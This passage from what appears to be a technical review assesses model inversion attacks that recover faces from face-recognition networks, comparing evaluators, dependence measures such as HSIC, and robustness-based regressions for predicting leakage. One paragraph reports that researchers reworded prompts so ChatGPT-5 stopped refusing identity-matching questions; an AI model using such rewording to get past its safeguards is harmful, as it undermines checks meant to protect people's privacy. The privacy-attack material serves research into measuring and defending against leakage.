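The order of the networks changed too. ResNet-18 leaked 11.9 points more than MaxViT under the standard evaluator, but 1.8 points less under Gemini. The 1.8-point gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was at most 0.3 points for both networks, but smaller than the variation of about 3.2 points across three wordings of the question. It is therefore safer to conclude that the large difference disappeared than that MaxViT leaks more.

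Defences can look better than they are for the same reason. On a ResNet-101 network, TL-DMI, which trains only the deeper layers on private images, cut attack accuracy from 84.69% to 34.17% under the standard evaluator, but only from 28.68% to 25.09% under Gemini. RoLSS, another defence, did worse than TL-DMI under the standard evaluator (43.47%) but better under Gemini (19.46%). Ho and colleagues suggest that TL-DMI gives the target network different features from the evaluator's, so fewer false successes transfer. If so, much of TL-DMI's apparent benefit came from this difference in features, and relatively little from protecting faces.

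### How reliable is the language model?

Gemini classified 93.84% of same-person pairs and 4.41% of different-person pairs of real FaceScrub photographs as matches. For CelebA, the figures were 94.88% and 8.25%. Changing the four reference photographs made little difference, and switching to Gemini 2.5 changed the result for the ResNet-18 attack from 28.37% to 29.08%.

ChatGPT-5 initially refused to answer more than three quarters of the questions. After Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, it refused fewer than 2% and answered yes for 95.19% of matching pairs and 5.57% of non-matching pairs. A tester who leaves refusals out of the count, or treats them as failed attacks, could get a very different attack accuracy from the same images.

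Reconstructions are harder to judge than photographs. Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the reconstructions that people accepted, but also 22.88% of those that people rejected. In a separate comparison with human judgement, Gemini did better than the standard evaluator, with a false-acceptance rate of 15.13% against 43.70%. But the standard evaluator did better against human judgement than the table suggests. With Gemini as the reference, its false-acceptance rate ranged from 41% to 99% across the 23 undefended set-ups. The human check left out the images that divided people, which may explain part of the difference.

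These errors matter most when few attacks succeed. Suppose that Gemini's error rates on the 215 images also held for the ResNet-18 attack, and let t be the true share of successes:

0.284 = 0.952t + 0.229(1 − t)

This gives t ≈ 0.08, so most of the reconstructions Gemini accepted would be failures. With the false-acceptance rate of 15.13%, t is about 0.17. Neither estimate is reliable, because the false-acceptance rate evidently varies between attacks. Gemini accepted only 1.56% of reconstructions made with the art generator, so it can't have wrongly accepted 15% of the failures there. A tester therefore needs people to judge a sample of reconstructions from the attack and network being assessed.

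### An evaluator trained to resist small changes

Smith and colleagues instead used adversarial training for the evaluator, keeping the standard architecture and the private photographs. This should make the evaluator rely more on visible facial structure and less on faint patterns that people can't see. The robust evaluator identified 93.3% of unseen FaceScrub photographs. The original and robust evaluators then scored the same reconstructions from the published Plug-and-Play Attack on ResNet-152 networks.

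| Target network, trained on FaceScrub | Standard evaluator | Robust evaluator | FaceNet distance (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.823 | 0.463 | 0.806 |
| BiDO | 0.754 | 0.494 | 0.832 |
| RoLSS | 0.474 | 0.470 | 0.858 |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 0.676 | 0.934 | 0.758 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 0.430 | 0.901 | 0.849 |

The undefended network leaks almost twice as much as the one with stronger adversarial training when measured by the standard evaluator, but about half as much when measured by the robust one. Switching to the robust evaluator also raised the score of the CelebA network with stronger adversarial training, from 0.266 to 0.734. The undefended CelebA network's score rose slightly too, from 0.459 to 0.518, so a robust evaluator does not always lower the scores of undefended networks.

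The robust evaluator also has weaknesses. Tang and colleagues warned that a defence against Type II examples could make Type I examples easier to produce, and later work on handwritten digits found that it did. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues examined a network proven to give the right answer for 87% of test digits and to keep that answer under any alteration up to a fixed size. They altered digits within that limit until people read them as different digits. The network agreed with people on 60% of the examples made automatically and 12% of those made by hand. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also reports that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such examples than undefended ones. This is a good reason not to treat the robust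 evaluator's answers as the truth, and Smith and colleagues do not, although nobody has shown that the effect is equally strong for faces.

### Why the errors point in opposite directions

Ho and colleagues conclude that the standard evaluator overstates leakage, while Smith and colleagues conclude that it understates leakage from adversarially trained networks. These findings don't conflict, because Ho and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks. Where the two studies overlap, they point the same way. Both ran the Plug-and-Play Attack on an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. The standard evaluator gave 87% in one study and 82% in the other, and the replacements gave much less: 30% for Gemini and 46% for the robust evaluator. (The networks and reconstructions were not the same ones, so the last two figures are not a direct comparison.)

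Both results could arise if an evaluator more readily accepts reconstructions from a network that relies on the same features as it does. The standard evaluator would then accept false successes from ordinary networks and miss real likenesses from adversarially trained ones. But the robust evaluator could likewise accept too many reconstructions from adversarially trained networks, and its score of 0.901 could be inflated just as 0.823 seems to be. Smith and colleagues favour another explanation for the high score, that adversarially trained networks expose visible facial structure that the standard evaluator misses.

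The FaceNet distances fit neither evaluator's ranking well. The undefended network and the one with stronger adversarial training have similar distances, 0.806 and 0.849, in a set of 13 networks that ranges from 0.758 to 1.225. The network with weaker adversarial training has the lowest distance. This suggests that adversarially trained networks leak about as much as the undefended one under this attack, and that 0.430 is too low, but it doesn't establish that 0.901 is right. Human judgements of those reconstructions would help to settle the matter, but neither team reports any. A language model could do a first pass on 5,000 images for about $1.44, at the price Ho and colleagues paid.

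The gains from adaptive attacks, at least, do not depend on the standard evaluator. When Smith and colleagues adapted the attack for NegLS on FaceScrub, the robust evaluator's score rose from 0.069 to 0.476 and the FaceNet distance fell from 1.217 to 0.796.

### What an assessor should report

Someone assessing the lock should save every reconstruction and score the same files with at least three evaluators: a standard one, a robust one and one that was not trained to classify the forty employees. The report should also state how often each evaluator accepts real photographs of the right person and of the wrong person, because a score means little without the evaluator's error rates. Scoring faces generated without guidance from the lock's network would show how many successes occur by chance.

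People should judge a sample, with mismatched pairs mixed in, and the report should state how often they disagreed. Some published work includes such a check. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), which describes attacks on models that process both images and text, annotators recognised between 53.42% and 61.21% of the reconstructions across three datasets. For forty employees, five reconstructions each makes only 200 images to judge. If an outside language model judges them instead, the assessor has to send the employees' photographs to another company, which may be unacceptable in a privacy assessment. An owner with suitable hardware can run Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, privately. It accepted 88.51% of matching FaceScrub pairs and 5.50% of mismatched ones.

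The number of employees people can recognise, beyond the number expected by chance, is the most defensible lower bound on identity recovery. A high score from a classifier alone is a reason to look at the pictures. A reconstruction may still matter even if people see no likeness, because an attacker could submit it to a face-search service. A close FaceNet match would be a sign of that risk. Comparing networks requires more caution, and an assessor should call one network more private than another only if the order holds under every credible evaluator. The order does not hold for the undefended FaceScrub network and its adversarially trained counterpart, so it is unresolved which is more private.

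## Predicting leakage from memorisation and statistical dependence

A good proxy would measure the information a network holds about its training images rather than what one search found. The oldest candidate is statistical dependence. A network can leak information about its training images only if something in it depends on them, so it seems reasonable to expect more leakage when dependence is stronger. Memorisation, in which a network stores individual examples as well as general patterns, would then be the extreme case.

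We call this the dependence hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues include a version of it in their general principles of defence, which is to penalise the dependence between a network's features and its private inputs so that the features keep less information about any particular record. If the hypothesis is right, the owner of the door lock could measure dependence once instead of running the attacks.

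### Influence, overfitting and predictive power

Wu and colleagues worked out one small case exactly. Their model takes n yes-or-no features and gives a yes-or-no answer. The attacker can query the model, and knows its answer for one person and all of that person's features except one. The influence of the missing feature is the probability that flipping it changes the answer, when all the features are random:

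Inf_i = P[ f(x) ≠ f(x with feature i flipped) ]

Whenever flipping the feature changes the answer, the attacker can tell which value it must have. Otherwise they have to guess. The best possible success rate is therefore

½ + ½ · Inf_i

This is the maximum over all attacks, and it doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Suppose a model reports whether an even number of 20 features are "yes". Every feature has an influence of 1, so an attacker who knows the other 19 can always infer the missing one. But if the attacker has only a 95% chance of being right about each of those 19, the success rate falls to about 57%. Wu and colleagues suggest estimating such quantities before releasing a model. For images, however, the attacker is missing thousands of pixels, and we learn very little from the influence of any one of them.

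Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, asked what a model reveals about the people in its training set beyond what it reveals about everyone else. They analysed the warfarin attack for a hidden feature with two equally likely values. Let τ be the amount by which the feature shifts the model's prediction, and let σ_S and σ_D be the typical size of the model's errors on the training set and on the general population. The attacker's advantage, which is the success rate on training members minus the success rate on other people, is

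½ [ erf(τ / (2√2 σ_S)) − erf(τ / (2√2 σ_D)) ]

where erf is the error function, which describes how much of a bell curve lies within a given distance of its centre. A model overfits when its errors are larger on new people than on the training set. Without overfitting, σ_S = σ_D and the advantage is zero. If σ_S = 1, σ_D = 2 and τ = 3, the attacker is right about 93% of training members and 77% of others, an advantage of 16 points. If τ rises to 10, the attacker is right about more than 99% of both groups, and the advantage almost disappears.

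So the advantage can be close to zero even when the attacker learns nearly everyone's hidden feature. Yeom and colleagues attribute that kind of leak to patterns in the population. This is defensible for warfarin but fits the lock poorly, because a network that recognises new photographs of employee 17 must have learned something general about that employee's face, and identity recovery exploits what it learned.

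Zhang and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that better models leak more. They define a network's predictive power for a person y as the average gain in the log-probability of the right name from seeing the face:

U(y) = E[ log p_f(y|X) − log p_f(y) ], where X is a real photograph of y

An attacker with a good prior p(X) can combine it with the network's probabilities by Bayes' rule, which gives an estimate p_f(X|y) of what the person looks like. When the attacker knows nothing else about the person, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues amounts to

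KL( p(X|y) ‖ p_f(X|y) ) = D(y) − U(y)

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the attacker's estimate, which is zero when the two match. D(y) measures how distinctive the person's photographs are and depends only on the data. Every gain in predictive power therefore brings the attacker's estimate closer to the truth. Zhang and colleagues varied predictive power by changing the number of training images per person and by adding dropout or batch normalisation, two common training techniques. The attack generally worked better against the more predictive networks.

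The two theories seem to conflict, because at the same training accuracy a network that overfits more is less predictive. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each attacker already knows. The attacker of Yeom and colleagues knows how features and answers are related in the population, so it can learn only about the training set. For the lock, that would mean already knowing what employee 17 looks like. The attacker of Zhang and colleagues has to learn this from the network, which is the more realistic assumption for faces. Their theorem also has a weakness, because its attacker uses the network's probabilities without correcting them. For example, multiplying the lock's raw scores by 1,000 would make it far too confident in its mistakes and so reduce its measured predictive power, but an attacker can undo the change.

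### Penalising dependence during training

MID, one of the defences in the earlier attack tests, applies the dependence hypothesis directly. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, add a penalty to the training loss:

classification loss + λ · I(X; Ŷ)

Here X is the input image, Ŷ is the network's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Reducing the mutual information to zero would make the output useless. If forty employees use the lock equally often and it always identifies them correctly, the output must carry at least log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits about the image.

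Mutual information is a poor measure of leakage from an ordinary trained network. Wang and colleagues split it into H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|X), and the second term is zero if the same image always produces the same output. If 1,024 equally likely photographs each produce different scores, the mutual information is 10 bits whether the scores reveal the faces in detail or differ only in the sixth decimal place. For neural networks, MID therefore adds a layer with random noise and penalises I(X; Z), where Z is that layer's output. The network computes Ŷ from Z alone, and processing a signal can't add information about its source (the data-processing inequality), so I(X; Z) is at least as large as I(X; Ŷ).

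The penalty has a more basic problem with identity recovery, because it limits what one output reveals about one input, while an attacker who has the network can run as many inputs through it as they like. A label-only attacker gets at most 5.3 bits from each query to the lock, but label-only attacks can still recover faces after enough queries.

### How to compute HSIC

*Bilateral Dependency Optimization* (2022), the paper that introduced BiDO, uses measures of dependence that don't require a noisy layer. The main one is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It is high when images that resemble each other also have similar features and images that differ have different features. Formally,

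HSIC(X, Z) = ‖ E[φ(X)ψ(Z)ᵀ] − E[φ(X)] E[ψ(Z)]ᵀ ‖²_HS

The functions φ and ψ turn an image and its features into long, possibly infinite lists of derived quantities. The expression between the bars contains the covariance of every quantity in one list with every quantity in the other, and the norm adds up the squares of these covariances. For suitable choices of φ and ψ, HSIC is zero only if X and Z are independent.

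Nobody has to write out the lists. To measure HSIC on a trained network, an assessor runs N images through it and records the features at one layer. A kernel, which is a function that scores similarity, then fills in two N × N tables, K for the images and L for their features. The standard estimate is

HSIC ≈ tr(KHLH) / (N − 1)², where H = I − (1/N)11ᵀ

Multiplying by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. For a household of four and a kernel that is 1 for identical items and 0 otherwise, features that distinguish all four people give 3/9 ≈ 0.33, features that show only "adult" or "child" give 2/9 ≈ 0.22, and constant features give 0. The value depends on the kernel and the scaling, so only values from the same code are comparable.

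BiDO trains a network to minimise

classification loss + λ_x Σ HSIC(X, Z_j) − λ_y Σ HSIC(Z_j, Y)

where Z_j are the features at several layers and Y is the correct name. The first sum discourages features that depend on the image, and the second rewards features that depend on the name. Another version replaces HSIC with COCO, which keeps only the strongest single relationship between the two sets of quantities.

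### HSIC does not track attack accuracy

Torp and colleagues checked whether defended networks have lower HSIC. They trained networks on FaceScrub, measured HSIC with BiDO's code after each of the four main blocks of layers, and ran the published Plug-and-Play Attack. The table shows some of their results. "Reweighted BiDO" is a variant they made to reduce HSIC, with λ_x = 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05 and λ_y = 0 instead of 0.5.

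| Network | Attack accuracy | HSIC, block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, no defence | 88.2% | 71.66 | 72.32 | 72.72 | 72.72 |
| ResNet-152, MID | 39.1% | 71.52 | 72.57 | 72.84 | 61.98 |
| ResNet-152, BiDO | 78.0% | 73.68 | 73.68 | 73.68 | 73.63 |
| ResNet-152, TL-DMI | 19.0% | 71.73 | 72.52 | 72.93 | 72.58 |
| ResNet-152, reweighted BiDO | 81.5% | 2.159 | 1.256 | 9.310 | 71.81 |
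| ResNet-18, no defence | 90.1% | 63.48 | 49.74 | 37.80 | 72.38 |
| ResNet-18, BiDO | 53.0% | 73.80 | 73.81 | 73.80 | 73.75 |
| ResNet-18, reweighted BiDO | 81.7% | 4.403 | 1.402 | 1.511 | 72.34 |

TL-DMI cut attack accuracy by almost 70 points and left HSIC practically unchanged. Standard BiDO, which includes a penalty on HSIC, raised it. On ResNet-18 the relationship even ran backwards, with higher HSIC at every block and much less leakage, although that network also lost 6.6 points of test accuracy. Reweighted BiDO did reduce HSIC drastically in the first three blocks, but attack accuracy stayed above 80%. (For the reweighted networks, Torp and colleagues attacked 75 of the 530 people, so small differences from the other rows mean little.)

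An owner who used HSIC to choose between these networks would choose badly. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* suggests by its title that dependence itself is irrelevant, but that is less clear. On ResNet-152, reweighted BiDO's HSIC is about 2 after the first block and about 72 after the fourth. The fourth block receives only what the first three pass on, so by the data-processing inequality its output can't contain more information about the image than the first block's output does. The low early values must therefore understate the information in the early features. A network could produce this effect by shrinking its early features and enlarging them again later. Under a kernel of fixed width, the early features would then all look nearly identical, though no information had been lost. Reweighted BiDO seems to have lowered HSIC much more than it lowered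 the information in the features.

Torp and colleagues note that BiDO uses only an estimator of HSIC, and they limit their conclusion about this experiment to HSIC as model inversion researchers measure it. The MID result is also hard to interpret, because MID's noisy layer comes after the fourth block, so none of the four values is measured where MID limits information.

The attack accuracies are also uncertain, because they come from the published attack and the standard evaluator, and most of TL-DMI's advantage disappeared under Gemini in the tests by Ho and colleagues. If that also holds here, the two networks' nearly equal HSIC would reflect their relative leakage better than the 69-point gap in attack accuracy. HSIC would still fail as a proxy, because attacks succeed on the reweighted networks despite very low HSIC in three blocks.

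### Networks that memorised random labels

Torp and colleagues tested memorisation more directly by shuffling the names among FaceScrub's photographs before training. The network could not learn what any named person looked like, so it had to memorise the photographs one by one. A ResNet-152 trained this way gave the assigned name for 99.6% of its training photographs and correctly named 0.1% of test photographs.

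The Plug-and-Play Attack failed against the network trained on shuffled names. The average FaceNet distance was 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a network trained on the correct names. The results for ResNet-18 were almost the same, at 1.251 and 0.781. Torp and colleagues don't report attack accuracy for the networks trained on shuffled names, because it has no clear meaning when a class contains many different people.

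That is also the main problem with the experiment as a test of the dependence hypothesis. Shuffling the names increased memorisation, but it also removed what the attack is designed to find. If "employee 17" labels photographs of thirty strangers, there is no common face to recover, however much the network has memorised about each photograph. The result shows that memorising a dataset isn't enough for identity recovery to work, but it can't show what memorisation would add if the classes still corresponded to people.

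Although the shuffled network almost completely resisted one attack, it would have almost no resistance to a very simple membership inference attack. In this attack, the attacker guesses that a photograph was in the training set if the network gives it the expected name. Yeom and colleagues prove that the attack's advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. Against the shuffled ResNet-152, an attacker who knew the assigned names would have an advantage of about 99.5 percentage points, out of a maximum of 100.

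The opposite combination also occurs. Torp and colleagues still recovered likenesses from networks trained with over 97% of each image's pixels deleted. Together with the shuffled-names result, this is good evidence that identity recovery depends much more on what a network has learned about a class than on how many details of individual photographs it has stored.

### Where dependence still matters

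The HSIC and shuffled-label experiments concern identity recovery, and Torp and colleagues limit their conclusions to attacks that recover the likeness of a class. For input reconstruction, the dependence between image and features is the right thing to study. If the lock's output for a visitor were independent of the visitor's picture, no attack could learn anything about the picture from it, and the conditional entropy H(X|Z) can give a proven bound on the attacker's error. HSIC is still a bad way to measure this dependence. A thief who obtained the first block's features from the reweighted ResNet-152 would have at least as much information as the fourth block's features contain, despite the reassuring HSIC value of 2.159.

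The risk of record reconstruction depends on how much one particular photograph influenced the trained parameters. Measuring this influence requires comparing the finished network with the one that training would have produced without the photograph, so the finished network's features alone are not enough. Differential privacy limits the difference between the two networks directly. For example, Yeom and colleagues prove that it keeps the advantage of any membership inference attack below e^ε − 1, where a smaller ε means stricter privacy. At ε = 0.1, this limit is about 10.5 percentage points. The guarantee does not cover reconstruction of a class's likeness.

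The gap between training and test accuracy is still worth checking, since the lock's manufacturer will normally have both numbers already. A large gap proves that the network leaks some information about which photographs were in its training set, and is a reason to check whether records can be reconstructed too. A small gap does not rule out such a leak. Yeom and colleagues altered a training procedure so that the resulting networks generalised about as well as before, but anyone who knew which secret queries to send could identify the training examples.

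## Predicting leakage from adversarial robustness

The shuffled-names experiment suggests that identity recovery depends on what a network has learned about each class. But two networks can recognise the same people equally well after learning different things about them, and an attacker can turn only some of that knowledge into a recognisable face. How easily small changes to an image fool a network is one clue to what kind of knowledge it has learned.

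### Robust and non-robust features

Researchers who study adversarial examples use "feature" for any pattern in an image that helps a network choose its answer, such as thick eyebrows. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features. These features predict the answer very well on ordinary images but no longer do so after a small alteration, and they mean nothing to people. Robust features still predict the right answer after the alteration.

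Let f(x) measure how strongly a pattern appears in image x, and let y be 1 if the image shows employee 17 and −1 if it shows anyone else. The feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robust if

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0, where δ changes no pixel by more than ε

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose that photographs of employee 17 happen to contain a texture too faint to see, which makes each of the 50,000 or so pixels in a 224 by 224 image 0.0005 lighter or darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A network that adds up all the pixels with the right signs would get a total of about 25 from the texture, which is enough to identify employee 17 if the total for everyone else is close to zero. Changing each pixel by 0.0005 would erase the texture, whereas erasing a pair of dark eyebrows might take changes of 0.3. The size of the change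 needed to fool a network is therefore a rough guide to how faint its patterns are. Faint patterns are also of little use for identity recovery, because an attacker who recovered the texture perfectly would have a picture that looked no more like employee 17 than before.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns carry information. They altered images slightly so that a network mistook them for another class, labelled each image as that class, and trained a new network on these images. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified ordinary images well.

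If this account is right, adversarial training should make identity recovery easier, because it discourages a network from using non-robust features. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, found this effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of objects and animals. They ran three inversion attacks, one using a generator, and showed that attacks previously considered intractable became feasible against an adversarially trained network. Their explanation is that most images that strongly activate a class in an ordinary network are meaningless to people, so a search for a high score tends to end at one of these. That would also explain the meaningless patterns the 2015 method produced.

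The division between robust and non-robust features is disputed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a fragile network might still hold recognisable fragments of a face. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing features. A network with many such blind spots could be easy to fool even if it relied mainly on visible features, so fragility is only an indirect measure of leakage.

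### Measuring robust accuracy

Torp and colleagues measured fragility with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that try to change a network's answer without changing any pixel by more than ε. The first two repeatedly move the image along the gradient and trim the change back to the permitted size, one pushing the image away from the right answer and the other towards particular wrong answers. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square, makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients.

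Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still gets right under all four attacks. Torp and colleagues used 1,024 photographs held back from training. Using four attacks guards against any one failing. At ε = 0.031, for example, a ResNet-152 trained with NegLS kept 78.2% accuracy under the first attack, but 0% under the second and third. The overconfidence that stalls a model inversion attack evidently stalls some adversarial attacks too.

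The usual ε is 0.031, or about eight of the 255 brightness steps in a digital photograph. At that size, almost every network in the study had a robust accuracy of zero, so the networks could not be compared. Torp and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement at 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001, all smaller than a single brightness step (about 0.0039). An ordinary image file cannot store such small changes, so the measurement is better understood as a diagnostic than as a simulation of a real threat.

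### A regression on 18 networks

Turning robust accuracy into a prediction requires some networks whose leakage is already known. Torp and colleagues used 18: undefended networks and networks trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, in two sizes (ResNet-18 and ResNet-152) and on two datasets (FaceScrub and CelebA), plus two with a milder version of TL-DMI. For each one they took the attack accuracy of the published Plug-and-Play Attack as the leakage and fitted

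leakage = β₀ + β₁·A_clean + β₂·A_0.0025 + β₃·A_0.0005 + β₄·A_0.00001

where A_clean is ordinary test accuracy and the other inputs are robust accuracies. They also fitted a Beta regression, which has the same inputs but passes their weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, so that predictions stay between 0 and 1.

Both versions fit the data closely. The linear version explained 0.93 of the variation in leakage after adjustment for the number of inputs, and the Beta version had a comparable score of 0.95. Their predictions were off by four to five percentage points on average.

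The table applies the linear coefficients to two of the FaceScrub networks, the undefended ResNet-152 and the one trained with TL-DMI. The last column shows each coefficient multiplied by the difference between the networks.

| Input | Coefficient, with 95% interval | Undefended | TL-DMI | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | −0.011 ± 1.033 | 0.958 | 0.911 | −0.001 |
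| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0025 | 2.299 ± 1.596 | 0.122 | 0.000 | 0.280 |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | 0.211 ± 0.234 | 0.899 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.00001 | 0.795 ± 0.778 | 0.960 | 0.867 | 0.074 |

The contributions add up to about 0.54, so the regression predicts that the undefended network leaks 54 percentage points more than TL-DMI. The measured gap was 69 points (88.2% against 19.0%). The prediction was somewhat too low for the undefended network and somewhat too high for TL-DMI, and both errors make the predicted gap smaller. Both networks were among the 18 used to fit the coefficients, so this example illustrates the calculation but doesn't test it.

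Leaving out clean accuracy slightly improved the adjusted fit, from 0.934 to 0.939, and Torp and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy is nearly sufficient by itself. But in 15 of the 18 networks, accuracy at ε = 0.00001 was within five points of clean accuracy. A regression can't reliably separate the effects of two inputs that are almost the same, which helps explain why the intervals for both are so wide. On its own, clean accuracy had a fit of 0.43, compared with 0.74 for the best single input, robust accuracy at ε = 0.0005.

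Eighteen networks are also few for a regression with five adjustable parameters, especially when they come from only a few training methods. When Torp and colleagues measured leakage with the IF-GMI attack instead, the fit fell to 0.63 for the linear version and 0.84 for the Beta version. For networks trained with NegLS and the two versions of RoLSS, the fit was 0.36 and 0.73, and clean accuracy alone predicted leakage about as well. They had expected the relationship to fail there because those defences hide the gradients that attacks follow.

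### Training a network to be fragile

The correlation could have some other cause. To test this, Torp and colleagues devised anti-adversarial training (AT-AT), which deliberately teaches a network to use non-robust features. It minimises

L(x, y) + λ · min over δ of L(x + δ, y′)

where L is the classification loss, y is the right name, y′ is a randomly chosen wrong one and λ sets the strength of the second term. At each step, the procedure takes a photograph of, say, employee 17 and picks another person, employee 5. It finds a tiny alteration that makes the current network answer "employee 5". The network then trains on the original photograph as employee 17 and on the altered one as employee 5. Ordinary adversarial training would label both as employee 17. Since the two pictures look identical to a person, the network can get both right only by using patterns that people can't see.

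Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, using the extra term (λ = 0.04) for five chosen at random. Average attack accuracy was 84% without the term and 6.5% with it. The average FaceNet distance rose from 0.79 to 1.22, so the result doesn't depend only on the standard evaluator. In their main comparison, the AT-AT network still identified 93.9% of test photographs, compared with 95.8% for the undefended network. But its robust accuracy at ε = 0.00001 was 11.9%, compared with 96.0% for the undefended network.

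This is good evidence that the training method causes the drop in attack accuracy. It is weaker evidence that non-robust features are the reason, because the extra term also changes the gradients that the attack follows. Two results count against the idea that the attacks merely got stuck. Smith and colleagues' adaptive attacks hardly improved on the published one for this network. On CelebA, the stronger IF-GMI attack reached 18.8% accuracy against an AT-AT network, more than the Plug-and-Play Attack's 4.9% but far less than the 79.3% it reached against the undefended network.

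However, more fragile networks were not always more private. In a series of five AT-AT networks with increasing λ, the last had the lowest robust accuracy at ε = 0.00001 (3.6%), but its attack accuracy was 7.1%, compared with 4.9% for another with a robust accuracy of 7.7%. The differences are small, and Torp and colleagues attacked only 75 people for most of these networks, but the results provide no evidence that robust accuracy can rank networks that are all very fragile.

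### The wider test

Smith and colleagues tested whether the relationship holds for training methods not used to fit it. They held out 32 networks trained with NegLS, Trap-MID, MIDRE, both versions of RoLSS, MixUp and two strengths of adversarial training, again on FaceScrub and CelebA but with ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. On these networks, the fit of Torp and colleagues' coefficients fell from 0.952 to 0.317, with a typical error (root mean squared error) of 34 percentage points.

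Smith and colleagues then fitted the Beta regression again to 16 of the networks and used it to predict leakage from the other 32. They did this four times, once for each measure of leakage. The 16 networks were all either undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, and Torp and colleagues had supplied most of them.

| How leakage was measured | Fit on the 32 held-out networks | Typical error |
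|---|---|---|
| Published attack, standard evaluator | 0.598 | 0.281 |
| Best of the published and adaptive attacks, standard evaluator | 0.655 | 0.205 |
| Published attack, robust evaluator | 0.701 | 0.164 |
| Best of the published and adaptive attacks, robust evaluator | 0.740 | 0.156 |

Better attacks and a different evaluator both improved the predictions, although the inputs stayed the same. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the weak attacks and the standard evaluator had hidden a real relationship. That is plausible for the attacks but less clear for the evaluator, because eight of the 32 networks were adversarially trained and the robust evaluator may overestimate their leakage.

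The fit also makes the first row look better than it is. The attack accuracies in that row vary so little that guessing their average for every network would have given a typical error of about 0.19, well below the regression's 0.281. The regression put the networks in roughly the right order but got the amounts wrong. In the last row, the same guess would have been off by about 0.26, so the regression's error of 0.156 is an improvement.

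For the last row, the fitted equation is

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = −1.917 + 3.142·A_clean + 4.662·A_0.0025 + 0.429·A_0.0005 − 1.229·A_0.00001

where p is the predicted leakage. The next table works it out for seven ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub. The measured leakage is the highest score that the robust evaluator gave to any of the three variants of the Plug-and-Play Attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.0025 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.00001 | Predicted leakage | Measured leakage |
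|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (used in the fit) | 94.3% | 5.4% | 85.3% | 93.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| TL-DMI (used in the fit) | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.6% | 46.4% | 33.8% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 6.8% | 78.4% | 90.6% | 61.9% | 47.6% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.6% | 48.5% | 65.5% |
| MixUp | 97.1% | 0.0% | 78.9% | 96.4% | 57.1% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 89.1% | 84.8% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
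| AT-AT (left out of the test) | 94.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 71.0% | 4.2% |

The equation correctly identifies the adversarially trained network but does much worse on the others. TL-DMI and Trap-MID have almost the same robust accuracies, but Trap-MID leaks about twice as much. Among the six held-out FaceScrub networks of this architecture that had no adversarial training, Trap-MID had the lowest predicted leakage but the second-highest measured leakage, and NegLS had the highest predicted leakage but the second-lowest measured leakage. On CelebA, the equation ranked the same six training methods correctly, but their clean accuracies ranged from 43% to 90%, and clean accuracy alone would have given nearly the same order.

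The AT-AT prediction is wrong by 67 points, and in the wrong direction, because the last coefficient is negative, so fragility at the smallest ε raises the predicted leakage. That coefficient was positive, at 4.39, in the original Beta regression, but it is negative in all four of the new fits. Clean accuracy, which was negligible in the original, now has a large coefficient in three of the four. Coefficients often shift like this when two inputs nearly duplicate each other, and the shifts have little effect on predictions as long as new networks resemble the old ones. AT-AT does not resemble them, because its clean accuracy is 94% and its accuracy at ε = 0.00001 is 12%. Smith and colleagues left it out because its training manipulates the quantity the regression uses as an input. When they fitted the regression to all 52 networks, including AT-AT, the fit under the adaptive attacks was 0.697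 with one evaluator and 0.773 with the other, but that left no networks to test it on.

The general relationship between robustness and leakage therefore has better support than any particular set of coefficients.

### Gradient alignment

Smith and colleagues suggest a geometric reason for the relationship. A generator can follow only part of the pixel gradient. Earlier research found that the gradients of robust networks tend to follow visible structure, such as the outline of a face. A face generator can reproduce that structure, so an attack on a robust network would lose less of the gradient.

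Peng and colleagues had already proposed measuring the usable part directly. Their alignment score is

cos φ = ‖P g‖ / ‖g‖

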